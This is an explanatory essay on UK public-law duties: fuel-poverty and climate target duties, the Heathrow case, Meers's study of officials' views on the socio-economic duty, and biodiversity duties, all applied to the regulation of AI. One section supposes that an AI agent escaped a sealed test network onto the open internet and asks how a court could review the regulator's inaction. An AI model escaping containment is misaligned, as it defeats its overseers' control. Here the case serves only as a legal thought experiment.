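Ministers also have target duties, such as the one in the Warm Homes and Energy Conservation Act 2000. The Act required the government to publish a strategy for ensuring that "as far as reasonably practicable persons do not live in fuel poverty", with a target date no more than 15 years away. The government then had to take whatever steps were "in its opinion necessary" to implement the strategy. It counted households as fuel poor if they needed to spend more than 10% of their income on fuel to keep adequately warm. The strategy aimed to end fuel poverty in England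 by 2010 for vulnerable households, such as those with children or older people, and by November 2016 for everyone.

The number of fuel-poor households fell from 1.7 million in 2001 to 1.2 million in 2004. But fuel prices rose by 72% between 2002 and 2007, and by 2006 there were 2.4 million fuel-poor households, 1.9 million of them vulnerable. It became clear that about 1.2 million vulnerable households would still be fuel poor in 2010, the deadline for having none. Friends of the Earth and an older people's charity took the government to court.

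The claimants lost in the High Court and again on appeal. Kay (2009), in *R (Friends of the Earth) v Secretary of State for Energy and Climate Change*, asked whether the minister had a duty "to succeed or simply to try", and decided that trying was enough. The claimants' barrister had argued that the minister could choose how to meet the target but still had to meet it. He also pointed out that "reasonably practicable" is a demanding phrase in health and safety law, where an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. On that reading, the government would have had to pay for every measure against fuel poverty unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

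Lord Justice Kay refused to carry the phrase over. The cost of ending fuel poverty depended on energy prices, which no minister controlled. The claimants' reading would also have put fuel poverty ahead of hospitals, schools and defence in every budget, which the government's barrister called "constitutionally startling". Kay agreed and admitted to some relief, because he did not want judges to set priorities for public spending.

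The Act still had some legal force. The government conceded that it could not drop the measures in its strategy, such as by abolishing winter fuel payments or ending funding for heating and insulation grants. A court could therefore hold ministers to the measures they had listed, but not to the result those measures were meant to produce.

### Duties to achieve a result

The Climate Change Act 2008 imposes an outcome duty. Since 2019 it has required the Secretary of State to ensure a 100% cut in the UK's net emissions by 2050, without limiting the duty to what is "reasonably practicable". Reid argued that judges should take the missing qualification seriously. The European Court of Justice had done so with similar wording when it refused to accept the UK's excuses for some British bathing waters that failed to meet a European standard. The legal scholar Christopher Forsyth had told Parliament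 the opposite about the climate duty, arguing that a target is something to aim at and that nobody can guarantee hitting it.

Even on his own stronger reading of the duty, Reid doubted that a court could enforce it directly. The minister cannot breach it before 2050, so a judge could reject any earlier claim as premature while there was still some chance of meeting the target. A later claim might be futile because the year would be over. Choosing a remedy would also be difficult, because an order to meet the target would only repeat the Act, while an order to take particular measures would require judges to make climate policy. Reid found it paradoxical that the plain wording makes a breach easy to prove but leaves the court little to do except state what is already known.

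Reid still thought outcome duties were worth having, because a government finds a law harder to abandon than a policy, and officials can cite the law when they argue for money. But a government can still abandon a law. The Fiscal Responsibility Act 2010 set outcome duties on public borrowing and barred the courts from enforcing them, and a new government soon had it repealed.

Since Reid wrote, campaigners have got around the problem of timing by relying on other duties in the Climate Change Act that already apply. The Secretary of State must prepare policies that he or she considers will enable the UK to meet its carbon budgets, which are five-year limits on emissions, and must report on them to Parliament. In 2022 Mr Justice Holgate ruled that the government's Net Zero Strategy did not comply with these duties because it had not dealt properly with the risk that individual policies would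 fail. He ordered the Secretary of State to send Parliament a report that complied with the Act. The government published a new plan in March 2023, and in 2024 Mr Justice Sheldon found that plan unlawful too.

Reid had expected courts to enforce duties to make plans, but mainly by checking that a plan existed. Holgate went further and examined whether the government had properly considered the possibility that its plan would fall short. As Chamberlain (2024) later explained in *R (Friends of the Earth) v Secretary of State for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs*, Holgate could do this because the Act gave him fixed numbers to compare the plan with. So the outcome duties have helped claimants win cases, although no court has enforced the 2050 duty itself.

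Chamberlain's own case concerned a duty without numerical targets. The same Act requires the government to publish a programme of "objectives" for adapting to climate change, along with policies for meeting them. One claimant was Kevin Jordan, whose council demolished his house on the eroding Norfolk coast after a storm in 2023. The objective covering places like his was to "improve the nation's resilience to future flood and coastal erosion risks". The claimants argued that an objective had to be specific and measurable, but Chamberlain disagreed. He thought that someone worried about heart disease might aim to run 5 km in under 25 minutes or just to get fitter, and that both were objectives in the ordinary sense of the word.

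The Climate Change Committee, the government's official adviser, had already concluded that the programme "falls far short of what is needed". This conclusion didn't help the claimants, because Parliament had asked the committee, not the court, to judge the programme's quality. The government had to consider the risk of failure only as far as rationality required, which Chamberlain called a low hurdle.

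Chamberlain found only one breach, of the public sector equality duty. Officials had told the minister that no department had reported any problem with equality, and Chamberlain held that such a nil return did not amount to due regard. But the officials had since written a proper assessment, and the minister had left the programme unchanged after reading it, so the judge granted no remedy. The claimants announced an appeal (Stone, *Campaigners launch appeal over UK climate adaptation strategy ruling*).

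### Policies with no statute behind them

The leading case on the legal force of a policy such as the AI principles concerns a third runway at Heathrow airport. The transport secretary backed the runway in a national policy statement in June 2018. The UK had already ratified the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, and campaigners argued that he had unlawfully failed to consider it.

The campaigners made two arguments. The first relied on the Planning Act 2008, which required the minister to explain how his statement took account of "Government policy" on climate change, as Chambers' *Is opposition to third runway at Heathrow Airport grounded* describes. The campaigners said that the commitment to the Paris Agreement was government policy. Their second argument, which did not depend on particular words in a statute, was that the treaty was so obviously important to a decision about a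 runway that no reasonable minister could ignore it. The Court of Appeal accepted both arguments in 2020, according to Legal Action Group's *The Heathrow decision*. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision that December, as UKSC Blog's *R (on the application of Friends of the Earth Ltd and others)* (2020) reported.

The second argument matters more for the AI principles because it concerns considerations that no statute requires decision-makers to take into account. A court will step in only if such a consideration was so obviously material that leaving it out was irrational, which Estates Gazette's summary of the ruling describes as the ordinary test for an irrational decision. The transport secretary had considered whether to take account of the Paris Agreement beyond what the Climate Change Act already reflected, and having done so, he was entitled to decide against it.

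In the Heathrow case, the Supreme Court held that a minister could lawfully decide against giving a climate treaty separate weight when he backed a new runway. By the same reasoning, a regulator could probably decide against giving weight to five AI principles that the government calls voluntary. The comparison is imperfect because the minister had considered the treaty, and the Climate Change Act already addressed some of the same issues. A regulator that had never heard of the AI principles would be easier to challenge, but the claimant would still have to show that its ignorance was irrational. The Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court disagreed about Heathrow, which suggests that the outcome of such a challenge is hard to predict.

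Parliament can give a policy more force by mentioning it in an Act. Sedley (1996), in *Regina v Islington Borough Council Ex Parte Rixon*, considered a law requiring councils to act under ministers' guidance on social care. He held that a council could depart from the guidance for a good reason but could not take a substantially different course. Without that law, councils could have chosen whether to follow the guidance, as regulators can with the government's guidance on the AI principles. Courts also generally expect a public body to follow its own published policy unless it has a good reason not to, so a regulator that promised in writing to apply the principles would have given claimants stronger grounds for a legal challenge than the government has.

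### One incident under five wordings

Suppose a frontier developer tells a regulator that one of its AI agents, a system that carries out tasks on computers by itself, got out of a sealed-off test network and spent six hours on the open internet. The regulator has the power to investigate but only acknowledges the report. Two months later a charity finds out and asks for judicial review. What the court can do depends largely on what Parliament or the government has told the regulator.

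| What the regulator has been told | What the court could ask | What the court could order |
|---|---|---|
| A nonbinding principle that AI systems should be secure | Was it irrational to ignore the principle? | Probably nothing |
| A duty to have regard to the security of AI systems | Did anyone with the power to decide consider security before leaving the report alone? | If nobody did, a fresh decision or a declaration |
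| A duty to have due regard to it | Did that person consider it seriously, with enough information for an incident of this gravity? | The same, though a breach is easier to prove |
| A target duty to make arrangements to ensure that AI agents stay inside test environments | Is the regulator now taking reasonable steps towards that goal? | Nothing on account of one escape. If the regulator has made no arrangements at all, perhaps a declaration |
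| A duty to investigate every reported escape within 30 days | Did it investigate within 30 days? | An order to investigate, or a declaration that it broke the law |

Under the nonbinding principle, the charity's best argument would be that a body with the power to investigate dangerous incidents can't rationally ignore a report of one. This would barely rely on the principle, because the charity could argue it even if no minister had published anything about AI. If the argument succeeded, the court could tell the regulator to decide again.

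Under a duty to have regard, whether inaction is lawful depends on why the regulator did nothing. If no one read the report, the regulator broke the law. If an official read it, saw that the agent had apparently done no damage and decided to spend the staff time elsewhere, the regulator probably complied. A duty to have due regard would make that decision harder to defend. A judge might ask whether the official had requested the agent's activity logs or had just believed the developer, much as the judges in the South Wales facial recognition case asked why the police had relied on their supplier. But those stricter requirements come mostly from equality cases such as *Bracking*, and might not all apply here. Under either duty, a regulator that lost in court could consider the report properly and still lawfully decide to do nothing.

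The target duty would probably help the charity least of the four duties, even though it mentions test environments by name. The regulator doesn't run the developer's network, so an escape is not in itself a breach by the regulator. The regulator could also improve its position before the hearing by hiring two inspectors and publishing a plan, because the judge would then look at those steps and not examine the two months of silence.

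A court can tell whether the 30-day duty was met by checking the dates. In 2021 Chamberlain ruled on a similar duty, which gave the health secretary 30 days to publish notices of the contracts he awarded. The judge made a declaration because the health secretary had missed the deadline in a significant number of cases and did not clearly admit it until shortly before the hearing. The claimant, Good Law Project, later lost the waiting-time case before the same judge.

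A deadline does not ensure a good investigation. Unless the Act said what the regulator had to examine, the regulator might comply by sending the developer a short questionnaire and filing the answers, and it would not have to act on anything it learned. None of the five wordings places an obligation on the developer either. The developer volunteered the report, and the 30 days would not have started without it.

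## What public officials expect of weak duties

Most decisions by public bodies never reach a court. The officials who made them know how much a weak duty mattered, but researchers have seldom asked them. In one exception, Jed Meers's *Blame Games in Reflexive Discrimination Law* (2026), several hundred public officials gave their views on a weak duty that Parliament had passed but that had never come into force in England.

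### The socio-economic duty

The duty is in section 1 of the Equality Act 2010. It applies to ministers, councils, police forces and some other public bodies when they make strategic decisions, such as setting an annual budget. They must have due regard to the desirability of reducing the inequalities that result from socio-economic disadvantage. A Labour government took the duty through Parliament in 2010, and the Conservative-led coalition that followed shelved it. Scotland brought it into force in April 2018 and Wales in March 2021. Labour promised in 2024 to do the same for England, but in April 2026 a minister told Parliament that the government was considering its next steps, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

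This duty is weaker than the public sector equality duty because it applies only to strategic decisions, not to everything a public body does, and bodies need only consider whether reducing inequality would be desirable. It is also harder to enforce. The barrister Huckle (2021) explained in *Socio-economic duty rules OK!* that the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, can't use its enforcement powers against a body that ignores the duty, because the Act does not protect people from discrimination for being poor. The EHRC can give advice, publish research and support people who go to court.

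Meers points out that a government can bring the duty into force without spending anything, at least on paper. The duty proposed for AI regulators in 2023 had much the same appeal.

### Two explanations of the same paperwork

The case for duties like this draws on a theory called reflexive law, which the legal theorist Gunther Teubner did most to develop. He started from the idea that schools, companies, councils and other parts of society each run on their own rules and priorities. The discrimination lawyer Sandra Fredman compares them to groups that speak different languages. Each group translates an outside order into its own language, and may then do something the lawmaker never intended. Supporters of the theory therefore want the law to prompt organisations to examine their conduct and work out their own response.

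The socio-economic duty prompts public bodies to act by requiring them to have due regard. They usually respond by consulting the people affected and writing an impact assessment, which sets out whom a decision might harm. Writing the assessment is supposed to expose assumptions and so make a risky plan harder to defend to colleagues. For example, an officer at the imaginary Tutoring Standards Office who must explain in writing why an AI tutor is safe for distressed children might notice that nobody has tested it with such children.

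Political scientists who study blame have a less flattering explanation for each of these steps. A minister who tells councils to consider poverty, but neither defines it nor funds the work, can blame the councils when poverty persists. Officials can protect themselves by pointing to a completed form, a habit that Christopher Hood, a leading writer on blame, calls "protocolisation". Consultation can involve so many people in a decision that nobody is clearly responsible for it. Anthony Kevins and Barbara Vis tested this last idea with a scenario in which a council cut services for homeless people. People were less likely to blame the council if it had held a town hall meeting first.

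Meers noticed that both theories predict the same activities, forms and consultations, so counting them can't show which theory is right. The theories differ on whether anyone thinks harder before deciding and on how officials react to enforcement. Writers on blame have often linked stricter enforcement to more defensive form-filling, and they generally expect officials to prefer less accountability.

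Emma Lees and Ole Pedersen offer a third idea, performative law, in *Performative Environmental Law* (2025). They mean law that is "just for show" because its commitments are technically binding but hard to enforce. They take their examples from the Environment Act 2021 and argue that Parliament designed parts of it this way. They don't think such law is always bad, and they accept that a due regard duty can have some effect, because court cases can force officials to put a subject before the decision-maker.

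Meers quotes Lees and Pedersen as attributing a hollow commitment to "a lack of capacity or intention". The difference matters in practice because more money might help a council that wants to reduce inequality but has no staff to study it, whereas it might only improve the wording of the form if the council's leaders have already made up their minds.

### What 267 officials wrote

Meers recruited his respondents from an online research panel between January and March 2025. He started with 2,152 public sector workers, excluding teachers and frontline medical staff, and narrowed them to 990 whose jobs involved policy. He then invited those who had worked on an equality impact assessment to answer three open questions, and 267 answered. They took 22 minutes on average and wrote 58,144 words in total. Meers calls them civil servants, though they included council and NHS staff. Because England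 had not brought the socio-economic duty into force, they mostly judged it by their experience of the older equality duty.

Most respondents supported the new duty in principle, but many described assessments that could have had little influence on policy. A senior policy manager wrote that officials do complete the assessments before the final decision, but so late that the policy is hard to change, and they have often already discussed it with outside groups. Another respondent called this "reverse engineering", in which managers choose the outcome first and then look for a way to appear to have met their equality obligations.

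An official in a central government department said that some colleagues adapted ideas from earlier assessments to the new proposal. The same official had attended boards where the assessment was among the papers but nobody could check whether the members had read it. One organisation used a spreadsheet with drop-down menus that allowed no answer between yes and no. A respondent from another public body wrote that "you aren't encouraged to be honest" in these forms, only to say that you have thought about equality.

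Meers concludes that public bodies widely fail to comply with the equality duty even when they produce an assessment. This is plausible, because the courts require a body to consider equality before it decides. But he does not say how many respondents described each practice, and people with a grievance may have written more. A late assessment also doesn't prove that officials considered equality late, since they may consider a policy's effects at the start and write them up at the end. The responses show that late and copied assessments occur in several kinds of public body, but not how common they are.

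Some respondents had seen the process work. One had read both good and terrible assessments and thought their quality depended mostly on whether senior managers took them seriously. Another's council had once employed a team to guide colleagues through assessments. After the council cut the team, the quality of the assessments became inconsistent.

Respondents repeatedly mentioned a lack of money. One senior officer worked for a council that was trying to avoid formally declaring that it could not balance its budget. The officer remembered when staff had time to draw up plans with local communities and money to carry them out, and wrote that those who understood equality work were now too busy keeping up with their main jobs. An NHS employee expected managers to cut funding for public consultation before they cut cancer services.

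Another respondent pointed out that better assessments would not make up for a lack of money. A council short of funds may have to close libraries, which would probably hurt poorer areas most. Councillors would learn of that harm from a careful assessment, but they would still lack the money to keep the libraries open.

### Why officials wanted enforcement

Many respondents wanted their work checked through independent audits and measurable results, and wanted senior managers to be held accountable. The theory that officials avoid accountability does not easily explain this. Meers attributes it to the leverage that enforcement gives junior staff over their superiors. One participant said that a "stick" gets managers' attention because staff can tell them "we actually have to do this legally". Another said that anything statutory gets much better support across an organisation.

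These remarks about leverage read like transcribed speech, although the survey took written answers. They may come from ten interviews Meers held before the survey with equality staff at six Scottish and Welsh councils, where the socio-economic duty was already in force. If so, the speakers had direct experience of the duty, but their jobs also become more important when the law requires equality work.

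If officials' leverage comes from being able to say that the law requires something, a nonbinding principle gives them much less. An official who wanted a regulator to pay for independent tests of an AI model could only say that the government would like it to do so.

Even so, legal force didn't prevent the box-ticking. The English respondents had worked for years under the equality duty, which is binding. The participant who praised legal compulsion said, for example, that it meant everyone had to attend training and the impact assessment had to cover the subject. Both are useful, but managers could agree to them without changing their decisions.

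No respondent mentioned judicial review or the courts when discussing enforcement. Lawyers have written a great deal about cases such as *Bracking*, in which a minister lost because her papers didn't show enough consideration of disabled people. Officials may feel the effect of such cases through templates and legal advice without thinking of them as enforcement. They may also regard a lawsuit as too unlikely to worry about.

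### The experiment

Meers then tested whether money and enforcement would change what officials expected. He invited the rest of his pool of 990, including people who had never worked on an impact assessment, and 432 took part. Each read a short explanation of the socio-economic duty and then one of four randomly assigned versions of the government's plans.

The versions differed in funding and enforcement. Public bodies would either share £20 million of new funding or cover the costs from existing budgets. The EHRC would either gain powers to issue compliance notices and specify what a body must do, or only publish guidance. Meers combined each funding option with each enforcement option, so he could estimate the effect of each separately.

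Participants rated how effective the duty would be, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). They also rated how far they agreed that it was likely to be a "tick-box" exercise, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average scores were:

| What participants read | Expected effectiveness | Expected to be a tick-box exercise |
|---|---|---|
| No new money, guidance only | 1.75 | 4.31 |
| No new money, enforcement powers | 2.02 | 3.88 |
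| £20 million, guidance only | 2.15 | 4.01 |
| £20 million, enforcement powers | 2.18 | 3.74 |

The first of Meers's two hypotheses was that officials would be most pessimistic when the duty came with neither money nor enforcement, and they were, on both questions. In that group, 38% expected the duty to be not at all effective, compared with 18% of those who read about a duty with both money and enforcement.

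His second hypothesis was that money would matter more than enforcement on both questions. He tested this with an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the spread of answers within them. The analysis produces an F-ratio, which is higher when the groups differ more clearly, and a p-value, the probability of seeing differences at least that large if the wording had no effect.

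The effectiveness results matched his expectations. Averaged over the two enforcement options, new money raised the score by about 0.28 points (F = 13.82, p < 0.001). Enforcement raised it by about 0.15 (F = 3.96, p = 0.047), which is only just significant at the usual 5% level. On the tick-box question, enforcement had the larger effect, lowering the score by about 0.35 points (F = 15.18, p < 0.001), while money lowered it by about 0.22 (F = 5.80, p = 0.016).

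Meers writes that the results support both hypotheses, but they support only half of the second. Officials seem to have thought that money would do more than enforcement to make the duty work, but that enforcement would do more to stop people treating it as a formality. This makes sense if a body with no staff can't do much even when it is closely monitored, and one that nobody monitors can get away with just filling in the form.

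Even that contrast is less certain than the F-ratios suggest, because Meers did not test whether the effects of money and enforcement differed significantly. The simplest comparison is between the two middle rows of the table, where participants read about one without the other, and those groups differ by 0.13 points on each question. Given the spread of answers implied by the published statistics, a gap of that size could easily be chance. The experiment gives good evidence that both money and enforcement improved expectations, but weak evidence about which did more.

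In the table, enforcement raised expected effectiveness by 0.27 points without new money but by only 0.03 with it. This could mean that officials saw enforcement and money as substitutes, but the interaction was not statistically significant (p = 0.138), nor was it significant on the tick-box question (p = 0.381).

Meers calls the effects large, but officials were sceptical of every version of the duty. Even with both money and enforcement, they rated its effectiveness at only 2.18 out of 5, and only 20% of participants disagreed that it would be a tick-box exercise. More money might have raised these ratings, since £20 million split among England's more than 300 councils is roughly £60,000 each, even if the police and the health service got none of it.

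### What opinions can't settle

The experiment measured what officials expected after reading a few sentences, and none of them made a decision under the duty. Random assignment gives good reason to think that the wording caused the difference in their answers, but not that the answers were right. Officials know a lot about how their offices work, but they also have an interest in larger budgets.

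This limits what the study can show about blame avoidance. The participants expected enforcement to reduce box-ticking, although much of the literature implies the opposite. They might still fill in forms more defensively if a compliance notice arrived, even if they sincerely want stricter enforcement. As a High Court judge, Lord Sales worried that the threat of litigation would have a similar effect on public authorities.

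All four groups read about a legal duty. Meers didn't include a group that read about a nonbinding principle, or one whose employer had no instruction. His results therefore suggest how officials think a government could improve a weak duty, but they can't show how much difference the duty itself would make.

### What happened in Scotland and Wales

The EHRC has twice asked public bodies that have the socio-economic duty about their progress with it. It published its first evaluation in March 2021, when the duty had been in force in Scotland for three years and was about to start in Wales. According to Huckle, Scottish staff said the duty encouraged them to review how they considered disadvantage and to make the process more formal. Some Scottish bodies said it had begun to change the outcomes of decisions, while others had seen no significant change. The Welsh bodies could only say what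 they expected, and many were unsure how the duty differed from what they already did.

Most public bodies added questions about poverty to their existing equality assessments. Because they used these assessments for many routine decisions as well as strategic ones, they applied the socio-economic duty more widely than Parliament had required. Meers (2024), in *Enacting the socio-economic duty*, found Scottish assessments that considered the duty for garden waste permits and the provision of janitors. He was hopeful about this, arguing that the duty could become a focus for wider changes in how an organisation works. It could equally mean that officials answer the questions because they are on the form, even when the decision has little to do with poverty.

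For the second evaluation, in 2025, the EHRC received survey responses from 35 of the 104 Scottish bodies it invited and 20 of the 39 Welsh bodies. It also interviewed five Scottish bodies. Scottish respondents said that tackling disadvantage had become part of strategic decision-making, although not everyone in their organisations understood or applied the duty. Most Welsh bodies had by then set up processes for complying, but they disagreed about how easy the duty was to apply.

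They named obstacles similar to those Meers's English officials had predicted. Dunton (2025), in *EHRC flags challenges posed by ‘socioeconomic duty’ requirements*, lists financial pressure, and poor awareness and high turnover among senior staff. Respondents were also unsure what "strategic decision" and "due regard" meant, even though Scotland had had the duty for seven years. Judges have explained due regard at length in equality cases, but evidently some of the people who have to apply it still find the phrase unclear.

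Together, the two evaluations suggest that the duty changed records and, in Scotland, probably some of the ways bodies make decisions. The evidence for changed decisions comes from what some Scottish bodies reported about themselves in 2021. The EHRC warned that its 2025 results came from a small number of volunteers and were not statistically robust. It had promised not to use the answers for enforcement, which should have made respondents more candid, but bodies that had ignored the duty were presumably less likely to reply.

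Scottish and Welsh bodies have been working under something close to the guidance-only version in Meers's experiment, since the EHRC can't issue compliance notices for this duty. Scotland had used similar wording in earlier laws, such as the Education (Scotland) Act 2016, which required ministers and education authorities to have due regard to reducing inequality. According to Wired-Gov's *Equality Commission reports on progress towards socio-economic equality*, the EHRC interviewed parliamentarians and officials who had helped shape such laws and concluded that the duties had not met expectations, largely because of too little accountability and scrutiny.

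### Whether assessments change decisions

The public sector equality duty has been in force for longer and applies to far more decisions, so it should have left better evidence. The EHRC came closest to examining decisions when it reviewed the equality impact assessments that Welsh councils had published and spoke to equality leads at ten of them. Local Government Lawyer's *Watchdog highlights shortcomings in equality impact assessments by Welsh councils* reports that the councils had processes in place, but the EHRC found no consistent evidence that they systematically used the assessments to inform decisions.

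Many of the assessments did not show how their information had shaped a decision, and few councils seem to have monitored the effects of their policies on people well. The EHRC called this monitoring the weakest stage of the process. It also found that where chief executives made the duty a priority, staff more often completed assessments and built the resulting actions into their plans. This agrees with what Meers's respondents said about senior managers. But chief executives who care about equality may also run their councils better in other ways, so their attention to the duty may not explain all the difference.

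These results are more informative than a survey because they come partly from documents, but they can't establish that the assessments had no effect. A council might drop a harmful proposal after an early draft and never publish an assessment of it, in which case the review would leave out the duty's biggest successes. A published assessment may also have had an influence that it doesn't explain.

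Wales also provides some evidence on whether making equality impact assessments compulsory helps. Welsh public bodies must carry them out, whereas courts in England have repeatedly said that the duty doesn't require them. Yet Senedd Research's *Protecting and promoting equality and human rights* (2022) cites research by the Wales Centre for Public Policy which found that Welsh Government officials often saw the assessments as a bureaucratic, tick-box exercise. During the pandemic, the Welsh Government made some decisions without any assessment. After the EHRC objected, it published one for each set of COVID-19 regulations. Pressure from a regulator can evidently get missing assessments published, but this example doesn't show whether the regulations became any fairer.

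The EHRC went further with the Home Office, which had failed to comply with the equality duty when it introduced its "hostile environment" immigration measures. The department had not fully considered how these would affect Black members of the Windrush generation, who came to Britain from the Caribbean and elsewhere in the decades after the Second World War. Civil Service World's *EHRC reminds departments of equality duties* reports that the EHRC secured a legally binding agreement with the department and says the department has since made significant improvements, including training on the duty. This is the regulator's assessment of its own intervention, and training does not show that immigration decisions changed.

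A stronger study would compare similar decisions made with and without a duty. The socio-economic duty could allow this, because it has applied to councils in Scotland since 2018 but not in England. A researcher could compare Scottish and English councils that faced similar budget cuts and check whether the Scottish ones did more to protect services in poor areas. Any difference might also reflect Scotland's separate council funding and poverty policies. The researcher could partly allow for this by checking whether the gap between Scottish and English councils widened after 2018.

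## What reviews of environmental and well-being duties found

Nature conservation offers a rough comparison because England, Scotland and Wales gave their public bodies different duties towards biodiversity. Parliamentary committees and auditors have also reviewed duties like these after they had been in force for years.

### The biodiversity duty of 2006

From October 2006, section 40 of the Natural Environment and Rural Communities Act required public authorities to "have regard" to the purpose of conserving biodiversity. The duty covered ministers, councils, utility companies and many others. A House of Lords committee reviewed the Act in 2018 and found the duty ineffective, according to UK Parliament's *The countryside at a crossroads*. The committee blamed poor awareness, poor understanding, no reporting, too little expertise, weak wording and no means of enforcement.

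Surveys suggested that councils were formally aware of the duty, but that often only one officer knew about it. Cotswold District Council said that councils still left most biodiversity work to their ecologist, and that corporate plans might mention nature but led to few specific actions. A nature partnership in Lincolnshire often had to explain the duty to staff, some of them senior, at councils and drainage boards.

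Central government seems to have been no better. Martin Nesbit, a former director at the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra), told the committee that he was "never particularly conscious that my department was under the duty". He guessed that one or two of the dozen or so people at senior management meetings might have known about section 40, and said that nobody considered it before making a decision. This is one man's recollection, but it is unusually direct evidence of how a public body makes decisions, because he was present when they were made. Defra was in charge of nature policy, and a coalition of wildlife charities said that other departments saw the duty as mainly Defra's concern.

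Officials who had heard of the duty did not necessarily know what it required. Defra withdrew its guidance for public authorities in 2015, and the Wildlife Trusts found the replacement web page of little use. The National Farmers' Union complained that Natural England, the government's conservation adviser, had simplified its technical guidance so much that it was meaningless to the people who needed it.

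Authorities did not have to report on what they had done, so nobody could measure the duty's effect. A requirement for councils to report on how they managed local wildlife sites had ended in 2010. The Association of Local Government Ecologists thought a council short of money had little incentive to act on a duty that brought neither reward nor penalty. The lack of reports also weakened the Lords review, which had to rely mostly on what witnesses said.

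The figures on expertise were clearer. Witnesses cited research showing cuts of at least 60% in councils' biodiversity work, and only a third of English planning authorities had an in-house ecologist. Elsewhere, planners with little ecological training often made the ecological decisions. The engineering firm Arup said that councils without this expertise left such decisions to the developer's discretion, and that nature rarely benefited. A regulator without AI specialists would be in much the same position if a frontier developer gave it a set of safety tests.

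Shropshire County Council criticised the duty's wording and enforcement. It saw little point in raising awareness of the Act when any public body could say that it had regard to biodiversity and chose to do nothing. The judge in the West Thurrock case had already called the duty weak.

The six causes are hard to separate. Low awareness may have resulted partly from the missing reports, since a busy director has little reason to learn about a duty that nobody will ask about. Many witnesses were ecologists or conservation groups, who would welcome a stronger duty and more jobs for ecologists. Shropshire's evidence is more persuasive than theirs because the council was describing how easily it could satisfy its own duty.

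Measured against the four levels of change, the duty seems to have put some mentions of nature into corporate plans, and the committee acknowledged that it might have raised awareness at first. There was little sign that it had changed how bodies made decisions or what they decided. Biodiversity kept declining, but that alone doesn't prove the duty failed, because the decline might have been faster without it.

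### Stronger wording in Scotland and Wales

Scottish public bodies had a duty to "further" biodiversity, and a 2016 law required Welsh ones to "seek to maintain and enhance" it. Both nations also required reports every three years. If weak wording and missing reports were the main problems in England, Scotland should have been doing noticeably better than England.

Natural England told the Lords committee that the stronger wording of the Scottish duty "did not prove to have any more bite" when people had relied on it in planning cases. Natural England works in England, so it was judging Scotland from outside, and it gave no figures. But the Association of Local Government Ecologists, which has members in all the UK's nations, was inclined to agree. It thought that a shortage of resources held back all three duties much more than their wording did. Other witnesses viewed Scotland more favourably,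 and one thought it slightly ahead on conservation.

This is some evidence that better wording and regular reports do not change planning decisions by themselves. It doesn't rule out an effect, because nobody had counted how often Scottish and English planners refused or altered similar projects. Scotland had changed both the wording and the reporting, so the comparison can't separate their effects, and the two countries also differ in their planning systems and land. Planning is also a hard test because wildlife sites compete directly with houses and jobs. A stronger duty might have more influence over how a council looks after its own parks, where protecting nature means giving up less. The Welsh duty was too new in 2018 to provide much evidence.

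The committee recommended that England consider the Scottish and Welsh wording if evidence emerged that it worked. It called more firmly for authorities to report.

### The English duty after 2021

Parliament rewrote section 40 through the Environment Act 2021, and the new version took effect in January 2023. The amended text, *Duty to conserve and enhance biodiversity*, requires an authority to consider "from time to time" what it can properly do to conserve and enhance biodiversity. The authority had to finish its first review within a year and must repeat it at least every five years. After each review it must set policies and objectives and then take action, unless it concludes that there is "no new action it can properly take". The authority decides which policies, objectives and actions are appropriate.

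This requires more than the old duty because authorities must now do more than consider nature when there is something useful they can do. It may also require less in one respect, because the old duty applied whenever an authority used its powers, so an objector could raise it against a particular decision. The new one works through periodic policy reviews. A council that reviewed its policies properly in 2023 could arguably approve a warehouse on a wildlife site in 2025 without breaching section 40, even if nobody had mentioned the wildlife, although it might still breach other environmental laws.

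The Act also requires councils (except parish councils) and planning authorities to publish reports summarising what they have done and what they plan to do over the next five years. The Lords committee had wanted authorities to report to the new environmental watchdog, but the Act only requires them to publish. Ministers can require particular figures, but authorities otherwise choose what to include beyond the summaries. Defra's *Reporting your biodiversity duty actions* says the department intends to refer to the reports in future reviews of its national plan for the environment.

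The first reports were due by 26 March 2026, according to Folkestone & Hythe District Council's *Biodiversity reporting*. A handful of councils' web pages give an idea of what the duty has produced, though they can't represent several hundred authorities. Burnley Council's *The Biodiversity Duty* describes its first review, from December 2023, as a summary of current and planned actions with some suggestions for later. Norfolk County Council's *Biodiversity Duty Reports* says that its review highlighted policies that already helped nature and identified where the council could do more. Norfolk dates that document October 2024, ten months after the statutory deadline for completing the review. Oxford City Council's first report lists its actions up to January 2026 and sets out a framework for a future strategy.

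Listing existing work is a sensible way to start, but it mostly records what the councils were already doing. These documents show that the councils' records definitely changed. Identifying gaps may also have changed how the councils plan, though it is too early to know whether they will pay to fill those gaps.

North Northamptonshire Council's *Biodiversity report for North Northamptonshire* (2026) covers February 2024 to December 2025. Midway through that period, the council's planning ecologist, Sarah Postlethwaite, told MPs that the council did not have the ecology support it needed, according to the transcript of the Environmental Audit Committee's *Environmental sustainability and housing growth* (2025). The council had two agency ecologists and one county council ecologist, which was more than it had had for quite a while.

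Iain Boulton of the Association of Local Government Ecologists told the same hearing that many councils employed plenty of planners but no permanent ecologist. He thought this was because the law requires councils to run a planning service. The biodiversity duty is also a legal requirement, but a council can comply with it without hiring anyone.

Later reports will also be hard to interpret because planning authorities must use them to describe biodiversity net gain as well, a separate scheme that makes improving biodiversity a condition of planning permission. If a report describes new ponds and hedgerows, the developer may have created them to meet that condition rather than because of the council's general duty.

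### Wales's duty to future generations

Wales has a much more ambitious law, which grew out of an older kind of duty. From the early 1990s, Parliament gave various public bodies duties concerning sustainable development, which means meeting today's needs without preventing later generations from meeting theirs. Jenkins (2002), in *Placing sustainable development at the heart of government in the UK*, concluded that these duties created no enforceable obligations but could be valuable as clear statements of policy. However, they were not very clear, because Parliament covered only some bodies and was inconsistent about what it required of them. The Welsh Assembly had one of the fuller duties. It had to adopt a sustainable development scheme, report on progress every year and assess the results after each election.

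The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 extended the idea to most of the Welsh public sector. It covered 48 bodies when Stokes and Smyth (2024), in *Hope-Bearing Legislation?*, described it, including the Welsh ministers, every council and the local health boards. Each body must "carry out sustainable development". To do this it publishes well-being objectives that maximise its contribution to seven national goals, such as "a healthier Wales" and "a more equal Wales", and then takes all reasonable steps to meet them. It must also take account of five ways of working:

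- thinking about the long term
- preventing problems before they occur or get worse
- considering how its objectives affect the other goals and other bodies
- collaborating with others
- involving the people its decisions affect

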